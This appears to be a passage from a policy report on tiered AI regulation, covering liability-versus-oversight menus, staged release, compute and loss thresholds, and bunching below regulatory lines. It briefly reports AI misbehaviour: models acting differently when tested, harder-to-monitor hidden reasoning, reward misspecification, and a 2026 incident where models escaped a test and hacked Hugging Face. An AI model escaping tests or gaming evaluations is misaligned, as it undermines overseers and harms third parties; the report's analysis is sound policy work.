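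Strict liability can't attract only safe firms under one menu and only risky firms under the other unless the alternatives differ. In the oversight menu, the alternative costs both types about the same, so liability is the option whose cost rises with risk. In the audit menu, the cost of the audit must rise with risk even faster than the cost of liability. If the audit track costs the safe developer a and the risky developer b, separation requires

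a ≤ sH and b ≥ rH

With full liability, the audit must cost the safe developer no more than $10 million and the risky one at least $100 million.

| | Oversight menu | Audit menu |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer chooses | Liability | Audit |
| Risky developer chooses | Oversight | Liability |
| Needed when developers can pay in full | Oversight costs $10–100 million | Audit costs the safe one at most $10 million and the risky one at least $100 million |
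| Needed when they can pay $300 million | Oversight costs $3–30 million | Audit costs the safe one at most $3 million and the risky one at least $30 million |

An auditor would have to be very accurate to meet the full-liability condition. Suppose an audit costs a developer $5 million in staff time, and the developer loses another $200 million by delaying a product if the auditor reports a serious danger. For the audit to cost a risky developer $100 million on average, the auditor must find the danger at least 47.5% of the time. For it to cost a safe developer no more than $10 million on average, the auditor must raise a false alarm at most 2.5% of the time. If the auditor catches only a third of risky developers, the audit costs them about $72 million on average, which is less than liability would cost them, so they will choose the audit and get the lighter rules meant for safe developers.

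The regulator can adjust these figures by adding a flat charge to the liability track. A charge of $30 million raises the cost of liability to $40 million for the safe developer and $130 million for the risky one. The auditor may then raise false alarms up to 17.5% of the time, but has to catch at least 62.5% of risky developers. Because the charge is the same for both developers, with full liability the audit must still cost the risky developer at least $90 million more than the safe one.

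Limited liability has a mixed effect on the audit menu. With assets of $300 million, the safe developer expects to pay $3 million in damages, less than the cost of staff time for an audit, so it chooses liability. Unless audits are lax, the risky developer does too, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. If the regulator adds a flat $10 million charge to the liability track, the auditor needs to catch only 17.5% of risky developers, with false alarms below 4%, which even a mediocre auditor might manage. The required catch rate is this low because limited liability makes avoiding liability worth much less to a risky developer.

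The risky developer shows that it is dangerous by refusing the audit, but it then ends up on a track with no transparency, where penalties deter it less because it has limited assets. Under the oversight menu, the risky developer at least ends up with the people who can test its models.

The audit menu also gives the regulator a reason to break its promise not to inspect developers that choose liability, because that choice shows they are risky. A risky developer that foresees this will expect an inspection whichever track it chooses, and may as well take the audit and hope to pass. The oversight menu has a milder version of the same problem, since a regulator could add new duties once the risky developers had identified themselves. According to Armstrong and Sappington, the best policy depends on how credibly the regulator can commit to future rules. A menu written into a statute would be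 more credible than one an agency could rewrite every year.

### Developers that misjudge their own risk

Both menus rely on developers knowing how risky they are, but developers can often only guess, so their choices reveal only how risky they believe they are. In the original example, causing harm costs a liable developer $1 billion and oversight costs $40 million, so a developer chooses liability if it thinks its chance of causing harm is below 4%. A developer that believes its chance is 2% when it is really 10% expects to pay $20 million, so it chooses liability and gets the lightest rules despite being dangerous.

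Mistakes in the other direction do less damage, because a safe developer that believes its chance is 6% will choose oversight and waste some money on testing. If misjudgments were random, the menu would still roughly sort developers. But developers may tend to be optimistic, because optimists are more likely to found AI companies and because developers profit from believing their products are safe.

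Some firms, such as start-ups still learning how their systems behave, are unsure whether they are safe or risky. A regulator could offer them a provisional track, though whether it helps depends on its terms. For example, a developer that thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky has an average chance of causing harm of 5.5%, so it expects to pay $55 million under liability and would choose oversight for $40 million. Suppose a provisional track lets it pay for tests that reveal its type and then choose between liability and oversight like everyone else. It has a 50% chance of learning that it is safe and choosing liability, at an expected cost of $10 million, and a 50% chance of learning that it is risky and choosing oversight for $40 million. The average is $25 million, so the developer gains if the tests cost less than $15 million.

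Developers that already know their type would skip this track, because they would pay for tests and learn nothing new. The menu would then separate three groups instead of two. This works only if provisional developers remain responsible for their models while they postpone the choice. If they could release models for a year with neither liability nor oversight, every risky developer would claim to be unsure of its type.

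### Staged release with testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that can release an AI system to some or all of a population over two periods. The system is useful to the people who buy it, but each user also causes some harm to everyone else, for instance by spreading false information. Nobody knows how large this harm is. Developers are at least as optimistic about it as society is, and the regulator can't see how optimistic a particular developer is. Releasing the system to a limited group in the first period may produce evidence about the harm, which everyone can then use to decide about full release.

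Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax that works like strict liability, making the developer pay for harm after it occurs. If the developer and society agree about the risk, the tax works perfectly because the developer takes all the harm into account. It fails when they disagree. Suppose users value a system at $50 million and society expects it to cause $80 million of harm, but the developer expects only $20 million. The developer releases the system because it expects to make $30 million after paying for the damage, even though society expects to lose $30 million. A developer that sees no risk will ignore the tax.

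The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. In this example, a charge of $80 million would stop the full release. Setting the right charge for testing is harder. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well and lead to profitable sales, so it wants to test on more people than is best for society. To correct this, the regulator would have to set higher charges for more optimistic developers, but it can't tell which ones they are. If it asks, developers will pretend to be more worried than they are in order to pay less. In a tiered system, developers usually have the opposite incentive, which is to look safe.

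A regulator that can't observe developers' beliefs has to set the same tax rate per user for all of them. Guerreiro and colleagues show that even the best such rate generally falls short, because the size of the test still varies with each developer's optimism. A more extreme tax could work by taking all of a developer's revenue if it chose any number of users except the right one, but in practice that would be a limit on the number of users.

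Their preferred policy sets such limits directly, in two stages:

1. If the regulator expects the benefits of the system to exceed the harm, it permits full release at once. Otherwise it limits the first release to a test group.
2. After the test, the regulator reviews the evidence and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The size of the test group balances the value of the evidence against the harm that testers cause. If κ is the number of users that guarantees useful evidence, a test on m users produces it with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With κ at 10,000 and α at one half, a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of producing evidence and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance. The best size, up to a maximum of κ, is

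m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

N is the population, and Λ compares society's expected gain from having the evidence later with the net harm one more tester causes now. If N is 1 million and Λ is 0.01, the test group is 2,500 people. A developer that ignored most of the harm and expected good news might have a Λ twice as high, and would want to test on 10,000 people.

The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is. Every developer in the model wants a bigger test than is ideal for society, so each will use all 2,500 places. Optimists and pessimists behave identically, which makes this a pooling outcome, but it is still the best one for society. Guerreiro and colleagues write that "Beta testing is not used to screen developer types". The test produces evidence that neither the developer nor the regulator had before, whereas a menu can only reveal what the developer already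 believes.

Staged release also works better under limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues examine a version of the model in which a developer can't pay more than its revenue. Charging for harm afterwards then fails even when everybody agrees about the risks, because the developer ignores any damage above that limit. Charging in advance leads to the right final decision, but the tests are too large. The two-stage policy still works because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

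These conclusions depend on how the economists set up the problem. In the 2023 version of Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo's paper, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to reach the best outcome. The best practical policy combines mandatory testing with liability, and it comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers have limited liability. In the 2026 version, testing followed by approval reaches the best outcome without liability.

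The 2026 model judges outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so if an excessively fearful regulator blocked useful systems, that would count as a success. It also assumes that everyone sees test results, so it leaves out developers that hide bad results and AI systems that behave differently when tested. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. The oversight menu also works best under those conditions.

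Financial regulators already use a similar approach, called a regulatory "sandbox", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have adopted the idea since the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015. AI developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Anthropic decided who got access and what to do next, whereas a regulator would decide under the two-stage policy. None of the five AI laws makes developers of the largest models wait for a regulator to approve their test results before release.

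Staged release also requires that the developer can withdraw the system if the test goes badly. A company can switch off a system that runs only on its own computers, but it can't get back copies that people have downloaded. When release is irreversible, the two-stage policy in the model becomes a single decision to permit or forbid the release, which the regulator has to make based on what it believes beforehand.

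## Does crossing a compute threshold reveal risk?

Three hypothetical AI developers are each deciding whether to train a larger model. Doing so would take them over a compute threshold into an upper tier, where the duties cost $25 million (all figures are invented).

| Developer | Attitude to safety | Gain from the larger model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful | $500 million | Crosses |
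| B | Reckless | $10 million | Stays below |
| C | Reckless | $500 million | Crosses |

A and C cross the threshold because they still come out $475 million ahead. B would lose $15 million by crossing, so it keeps its model small. The strict tier now holds one careful developer and one reckless one, while B, which is also reckless, stays outside it. The regulator has learned from these choices which developers profit most from compute.

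No price would separate A from C, because they have the same amount to gain and the duties cost them the same, so the single-crossing condition fails. If the duties cost $5 million, all three developers would cross, and at $600 million none would.

A threshold can still say something about recklessness if reckless developers tend to gain more from compute than careful ones. The arithmetic is

odds that a developer above the line is reckless = odds for all developers × (share of reckless developers that cross ÷ share of careful developers that cross)

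In a group of 50 careful and 50 reckless developers, if 10 of each cross the compute threshold, a developer above it has a 50% chance of being reckless, the same as any developer in the group. If 15 reckless and 5 careful developers cross, the chance rises to 75%. If 5 reckless and 15 careful developers cross, it falls to 25%, and the strict duties apply mostly to careful developers. It isn't obvious which case is closest to reality. A developer that spends little on safety has more money left for chips, but a careful one may find it easier to win business customers.

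But risk depends on capability as well as recklessness. A reckless developer with a weak model can't do much damage, and even A becomes more dangerous as its models become more capable. So a compute threshold could be useful even if it reveals nothing about a developer's attitude, as long as more compute reliably means a more dangerous model.

### The case for compute

In 2024 there were good reasons to think that crossing a compute threshold revealed risk. Heim and Koessler relied on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error. Training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and models had become steadily more capable. Compute is also known early, and because large training runs are expensive, a threshold spares small developers without a special exemption.

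Even avoiding the threshold partly defeats itself, they argued, because the weaker model that results is generally less of a danger.

Heim and Koessler knew of two weaknesses in compute thresholds. Improvements made after the main training run could raise a model's capabilities by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold in the US state laws. Better algorithms were also reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Heim and Koessler expected this reduction to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust.

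### How newer training methods weaken the link

Most of a model's compute used to go into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that governments had built their rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI described those methods in an essay written later that year with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have found several ways to make a model more capable that add little to its total training compute.

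The most important is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with this extra training. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest of a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from the extra compute o1 uses when it answers, which isn't training compute.

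A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. Most compute rules count only the student's training. If a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to train a student with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the student is below the 10^26 threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model above it.

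The teacher model may belong to another company. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and producing such text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate training text, but President Biden's 2023 order didn't. Developers also spend compute on reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI found that compute rules left these out. After training, a model can do much more if it is given tools to run code and search the web.

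Epoch AI doubts that lowering the threshold from time to time is enough when several methods are changing at once and interacting in poorly understood ways. Regulators could rely on that approach if only pretraining algorithms were improving. Epoch AI still thinks compute could help regulators pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

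Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the same time, and developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's figures from December 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models used. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Some of these were among the most capable models anyone had built. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving it out.

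"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold still catches Anthropic's largest models.

Kaplan thinks this may not last. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capability. As AI makes researchers more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into generating training data and running experiments, and a threshold for individual models doesn't count the experiments.

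### Would pretraining loss be a better measure?

Pretraining loss is a model's average error when predicting unseen text. It is a more direct measure of capability than compute is, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even without extra compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to exceed a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

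Pachocki argues that loss gives warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. When OpenAI's loss reached about 0.76, its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and nobody could have predicted that this would happen at that level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

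Kaplan's disclosure was a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare loss with a model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

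| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The three Claude models also differ in capability but not in loss.

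GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't measure such gains.

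These figures also weaken the argument for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler infer loss from compute, capability from loss, and risk from capability. Better algorithms have made the first inference less reliable, and reinforcement learning has made the second less reliable.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily manipulate their loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. A developer that wanted its loss to look worse could change how it winds down the pretraining run, or add a second training objective, without harming the finished product. This would cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad set of capability tests is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results.

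If a developer uses less compute, customers will notice that the model is weaker, unless the developer makes up the difference with better algorithms or distillation.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to use small base models and push reinforcement learning harder, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If one rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can make that behaviour much worse.

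### A more capable model can be safer

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure risk. Suppose 1,000 people try to get a model's help with a serious cyberattack (the numbers are again invented). A strong model could help 500 of them, but its safeguards block all but 5 of those attempts. A weaker model with no safeguards helps 100.

successful attempts = people who try × share the model is able to help × share its safeguards let through

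That gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 for the strong model and 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 for the weak one. The strong model is safer as long as its safeguards block more than 80% of those attempts. If they blocked only 75%, it would help 125 people and be more dangerous than the weak one. The strong model might also enable worse attacks, and anyone who can download a model can try to strip out its safeguards, so the comparison has to include how severe the harm is and how the developer releases the model.

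Anthropic has published an automated audit of four models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. All four had the same kind of training after pretraining. According to 机器之心, scores improved as the pretrained models got larger, falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If this held generally, compute would be a misleading guide to whether models misbehave of their own accord, because models above a threshold would behave better than those below it.

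However, four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. Models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The audit measures how a model tends to behave, but the damage a model could do if it misbehaved or a criminal misused it still grows with capability.

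In the example at the start, A and C may train equally capable models and differ only in their safeguards, in which case their compute figures would be identical.

### What this means for laws that use 10^26

Under the state laws, a developer counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the compute threshold. But in California, even a large frontier developer can release a distilled model at 5 × 10^25 operations without a risk summary.

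A developer whose largest model stays at 9 × 10^25 isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It could earn $10 billion a year from some of the most capable models in the world, and the state still wouldn't require a safety framework from it. If Kaplan is right about where algorithms are heading, such a company could realistically emerge.

In a serious incident in 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, says the incident fell outside the regulations because they rely on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish was arguing for a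 lower threshold at the time, but the example is still some evidence against the existing one.

South Korea's law has the same weakness, since it requires 10^26 FLOP as well as its two other conditions. The EU is less exposed because its threshold is ten times lower and the European Commission can designate a model below it. But the lower threshold only delays the problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years.

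### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers are also building larger models, so more of them will cross any fixed threshold. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that uses a tenth of the leader's compute will reach the leader's present level in about 20 months. Its model may be far behind the frontier by then, but it will still be in the tier that lawmakers meant for frontier models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models compute thresholds would affect. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method but started from projected spending on developers' largest training runs.

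| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate of public models | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's forecast | No figure | About 30 (10 to 80, depending on the scenario) |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning's forecast | 165 (90% range: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% range: 45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, Epoch AI's forecast | No figure | 235 (61 to 528, depending on the scenario) |

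It is hard to tell whether the forecasts are on track because Epoch AI's public list ends around mid-2025. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that models may be crossing the higher threshold more slowly than expected, and that outside estimates tend to be too high. The speculative estimate that put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, above 10^26 seems less reliable now that most of its more capable successors are known to have used less compute than that.

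Larger training runs bring mediocre models into the strict tier, while better algorithms let capable models fall below its threshold. These trends don't cancel out, and Heim and Koessler noted that they leave it unclear which way to move the threshold. Lowering it to cover the efficient frontier models would also bring in many mediocre ones, and more frontier models would fall below it if it were raised to exclude the mediocre ones.

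Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would make a regulator's workload predictable. But a developer couldn't be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which most of them keep secret. A model could also drop below the threshold because another developer trained a bigger one, which wouldn't make the first model any safer.

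### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Anthropic wants to lower the compute threshold. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models. McCandlish says the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. Outsiders can't check this because the competitors' figures are secret, but a company would be unlikely to invent such a claim.

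The proposal became part of a national debate at the end of November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that rules meant for the most advanced AI would then also apply to small companies and independent developers, and would protect rich laboratories from competition because those laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

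Sacks's comparison looked weaker four days later. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below the compute they used. Leading models from other companies may well have used 10^27 FLOP, but a threshold at that level would miss equally capable models that a more efficient developer trained with less compute.

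The point about cost is stronger. At 2024 prices, the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the upper tier cost $25 million, as in the example above, complying would cost more than three times as much as the computing. A federal law would spare start-ups if it applied the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, and defined "large" by revenue, as the states do. A law that used the compute threshold alone would burden them as Sacks describes.

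### Revenue and company-level triggers

Regulating companies instead of models avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI suggested this as one option, because a regulator would no longer need to decide which operations count as training a model. Revenue is the simplest trigger. It doesn't depend on how models are trained, and it exempts companies that can't afford to comply.

A revenue trigger needs to be combined with a criterion specific to AI, or the strict tier would include supermarkets and oil companies. A revenue trigger also favours investors in young companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a large portfolio of AI start-ups, many of which could train powerful models for years before their revenue brought them under any strict duties. The firm therefore has a financial interest in such a trigger, though that doesn't make the argument about costs wrong.

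A threshold could instead count a company's total compute, including compute used for experiments, training data and models it never releases. This would fit Kaplan's account of where the compute now goes, and would cover work that outsiders don't see. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

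California may move partly in this direction. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes recommendations that Governor Newsom's administration published on 16 November 2026. They would need the legislature's approval. One would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A developer that hands more of its research to AI may be speeding up even if its training runs get no larger.

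None of these triggers would separate A from C, because both have a large business and plenty of chips, and both might automate their research. The most promising company-level measure under discussion for telling them apart is how well a company oversees the AI agents working on its systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, alongside AI's share of the research and the allocation of compute. A careful developer should do better on oversight than a reckless one of the same size. But oversight, unlike revenue, can't be checked against invoices or audited accounts, and the developer collects most of the data.

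## How do developers respond to a regulatory line?

In the example above, Developer B stayed below the compute threshold because a larger model would have earned it only $10 million. The example gave each developer two sizes to choose from, but real developers can train a model of any size. A developer that wants a training run slightly above the threshold can therefore shrink it to fit below, and none of the five AI laws forbids this.

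Economists call a sudden jump in cost at a threshold a notch. The crowding of firms just below it is called bunching.

### The arithmetic of stopping short

Suppose each developer has a best run, the amount of training compute that would earn it the most money if there were no tiers. Any other amount costs it some profit:

lost profit = $400 million × d²

Here d is the distance between the chosen run and the best run in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold difference counts as 1. The $400 million is invented, but the square reflects a general pattern in which small departures from the best size matter little and larger ones quickly become more harmful. A developer whose run is half the best size loses about $36 million, and one whose run is a tenth of it loses $400 million.

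Suppose that crossing 10^26 FLOP brings duties that cost $25 million. A developer whose best run is 1.2 × 10^26 would lose about $2.5 million by stopping at the line, so it stops, while one whose best run is 3 × 10^26 would lose $91 million, so it crosses. The loss from stopping equals the cost of the duties when 400d² = 25, which gives d = 0.25, or a best run of about 1.8 × 10^26. Every developer whose best run is between 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^26 therefore stops at the line. Nobody trains a model in that range, because a developer that has accepted the duties has no reason to train less than its best run.

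If crossing costs K million dollars, the gap extends √(K/400) orders of magnitude above the line.

| Cost of crossing | Largest best run that stops at the line | Compute that this developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11% |
| $25 million | 1.8 × 10^26 | 44% |
| $100 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | 68% |

A regulator that makes the upper tier stricter therefore loses some of the developers it wanted to cover. As Heim and Koessler argued, a developer that stays below the threshold at least has a weaker model. But the developer at 1.2 × 10^26 gives up only 17% of its compute and avoids all the duties.

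The developers that stop at the line aren't necessarily the safe ones. The choice to stop or cross mostly reflects how much a developer gains from more compute. If a developer with a bigger business lost $1,600 million × d² by stopping, it would stop only if its best run were below about 1.3 × 10^26, however safe or dangerous its models were.

The cost of crossing the line can also differ between developers. Suppose two developers would each do best with a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and stopping at the line would cost each of them about $12 million. The careful one already tests its models thoroughly, so the duties would add only $4 million to its costs. The reckless one would have to spend $25 million to build a testing programme. The careful developer therefore crosses and the reckless one stops, so the regulator supervises the developer that needs it less. The reckless developer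 might cross too if it expected to meet the duties with a superficial programme that cost less than $12 million.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence of bunching comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50. The United States had no similar bulge.

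Garicano and colleagues used the size of the distortion to estimate what the rules cost. On logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls in a straight line as firm size increases. In France the line drops at 50 employees and then continues at the same slope. They concluded that the rules mostly add to the cost of each worker, because a one-off cost would produce a spike at 49 and a gap after it but wouldn't lower the line for larger firms. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and that the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

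The tax records, however, contain the number of employees each firm declares. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, instead counted employees from payroll records, which employers file for social security and can be fined heavily for getting wrong. When they applied the tax form's definition of size to these records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

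Honest mistakes can't easily explain the difference, because the share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49. Compliance with the law also seemed to depend on the declared number. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce passed 49. The legal headcount is complicated and private, but anyone can look up the declared one, including a union searching for firms that should have a council. Firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as those that didn't.

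This weakens the case that the rules kept firms small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) argue in a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that the rules may cost less than studies that assume full compliance have found. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and saw a less distinct jump, but they estimated similar costs because their estimate depends mainly on the drop in the line above 50 employees and less on the spike. The size of the economic loss remains in dispute, but most of the spike seems to have come from firms under-reporting their size. Similarly, a spike in the compute that AI developers report wouldn't prove that they had trained smaller models.

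### Banks below $10 billion

Banks provide better evidence that firms hold back to avoid crossing a regulatory line. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 subjected US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to an additional regulator, a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit-card payments, and annual tests of whether they could survive a recession.

*Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks with assets of $9–11 billion in the periods about five years before and after the Dodd-Frank Act, counting each bank once per quarter. The share below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it. The paper found no such shift among banks with $7–9 billion or $11–13 billion. Before the Act, 15% of the banks just below the line crossed it and stayed above it for the next four quarters (25 of 167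 observations). Afterwards, 7% did (16 of 217).

Alvero, Ando and Xiao's *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2022) also found banks crowding just below $10 billion in assets, using about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion for every 100 with $9–10 billion. After the Act, there were 42. Banks didn't crowd below $20 billion or $40 billion, so they weren't simply attracted to round numbers. The crowding shrank when Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

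Like the French study, this one works backwards from bunching to cost:

cost as a share of profit ≈ 1 − (1 + g)e^(−g)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the preferred size of the largest bank that holds back to the threshold. Alvero and colleagues estimate that preferred size at around $11 billion, which makes g about 0.095 and the cost about 0.4% of annual profit. For small values of g, the formula is close to g²/2, a square like the one in the compute example. This is why a bank might give up 9% of its size to avoid a cost of less than half a percent of profit.

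Banks themselves reported much higher costs, 1.8% of profit in one survey and 9.9% in another. With enough data, a regulator could use the same method to check AI developers' complaints about the cost of an upper tier. A wide gap above the line, but not a narrow one, would support those complaints.

Part of the banks' response was a real change in lending, not just in accounting. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) studied an older $250 million threshold, which a 1995 reform added to the rules that encourage banks to serve poorer areas. Banks bunched below it, and those near it began to reject more loan applications from the areas the rules were meant to help. Other banks didn't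 make up the difference.

Avoidance can also help the biggest firms. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the Act increased the market share of banks above $50 billion, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered. An AI threshold could have a similar effect if it discouraged second-tier developers from catching up with the leaders.

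### Chemical plants that drop out of the record

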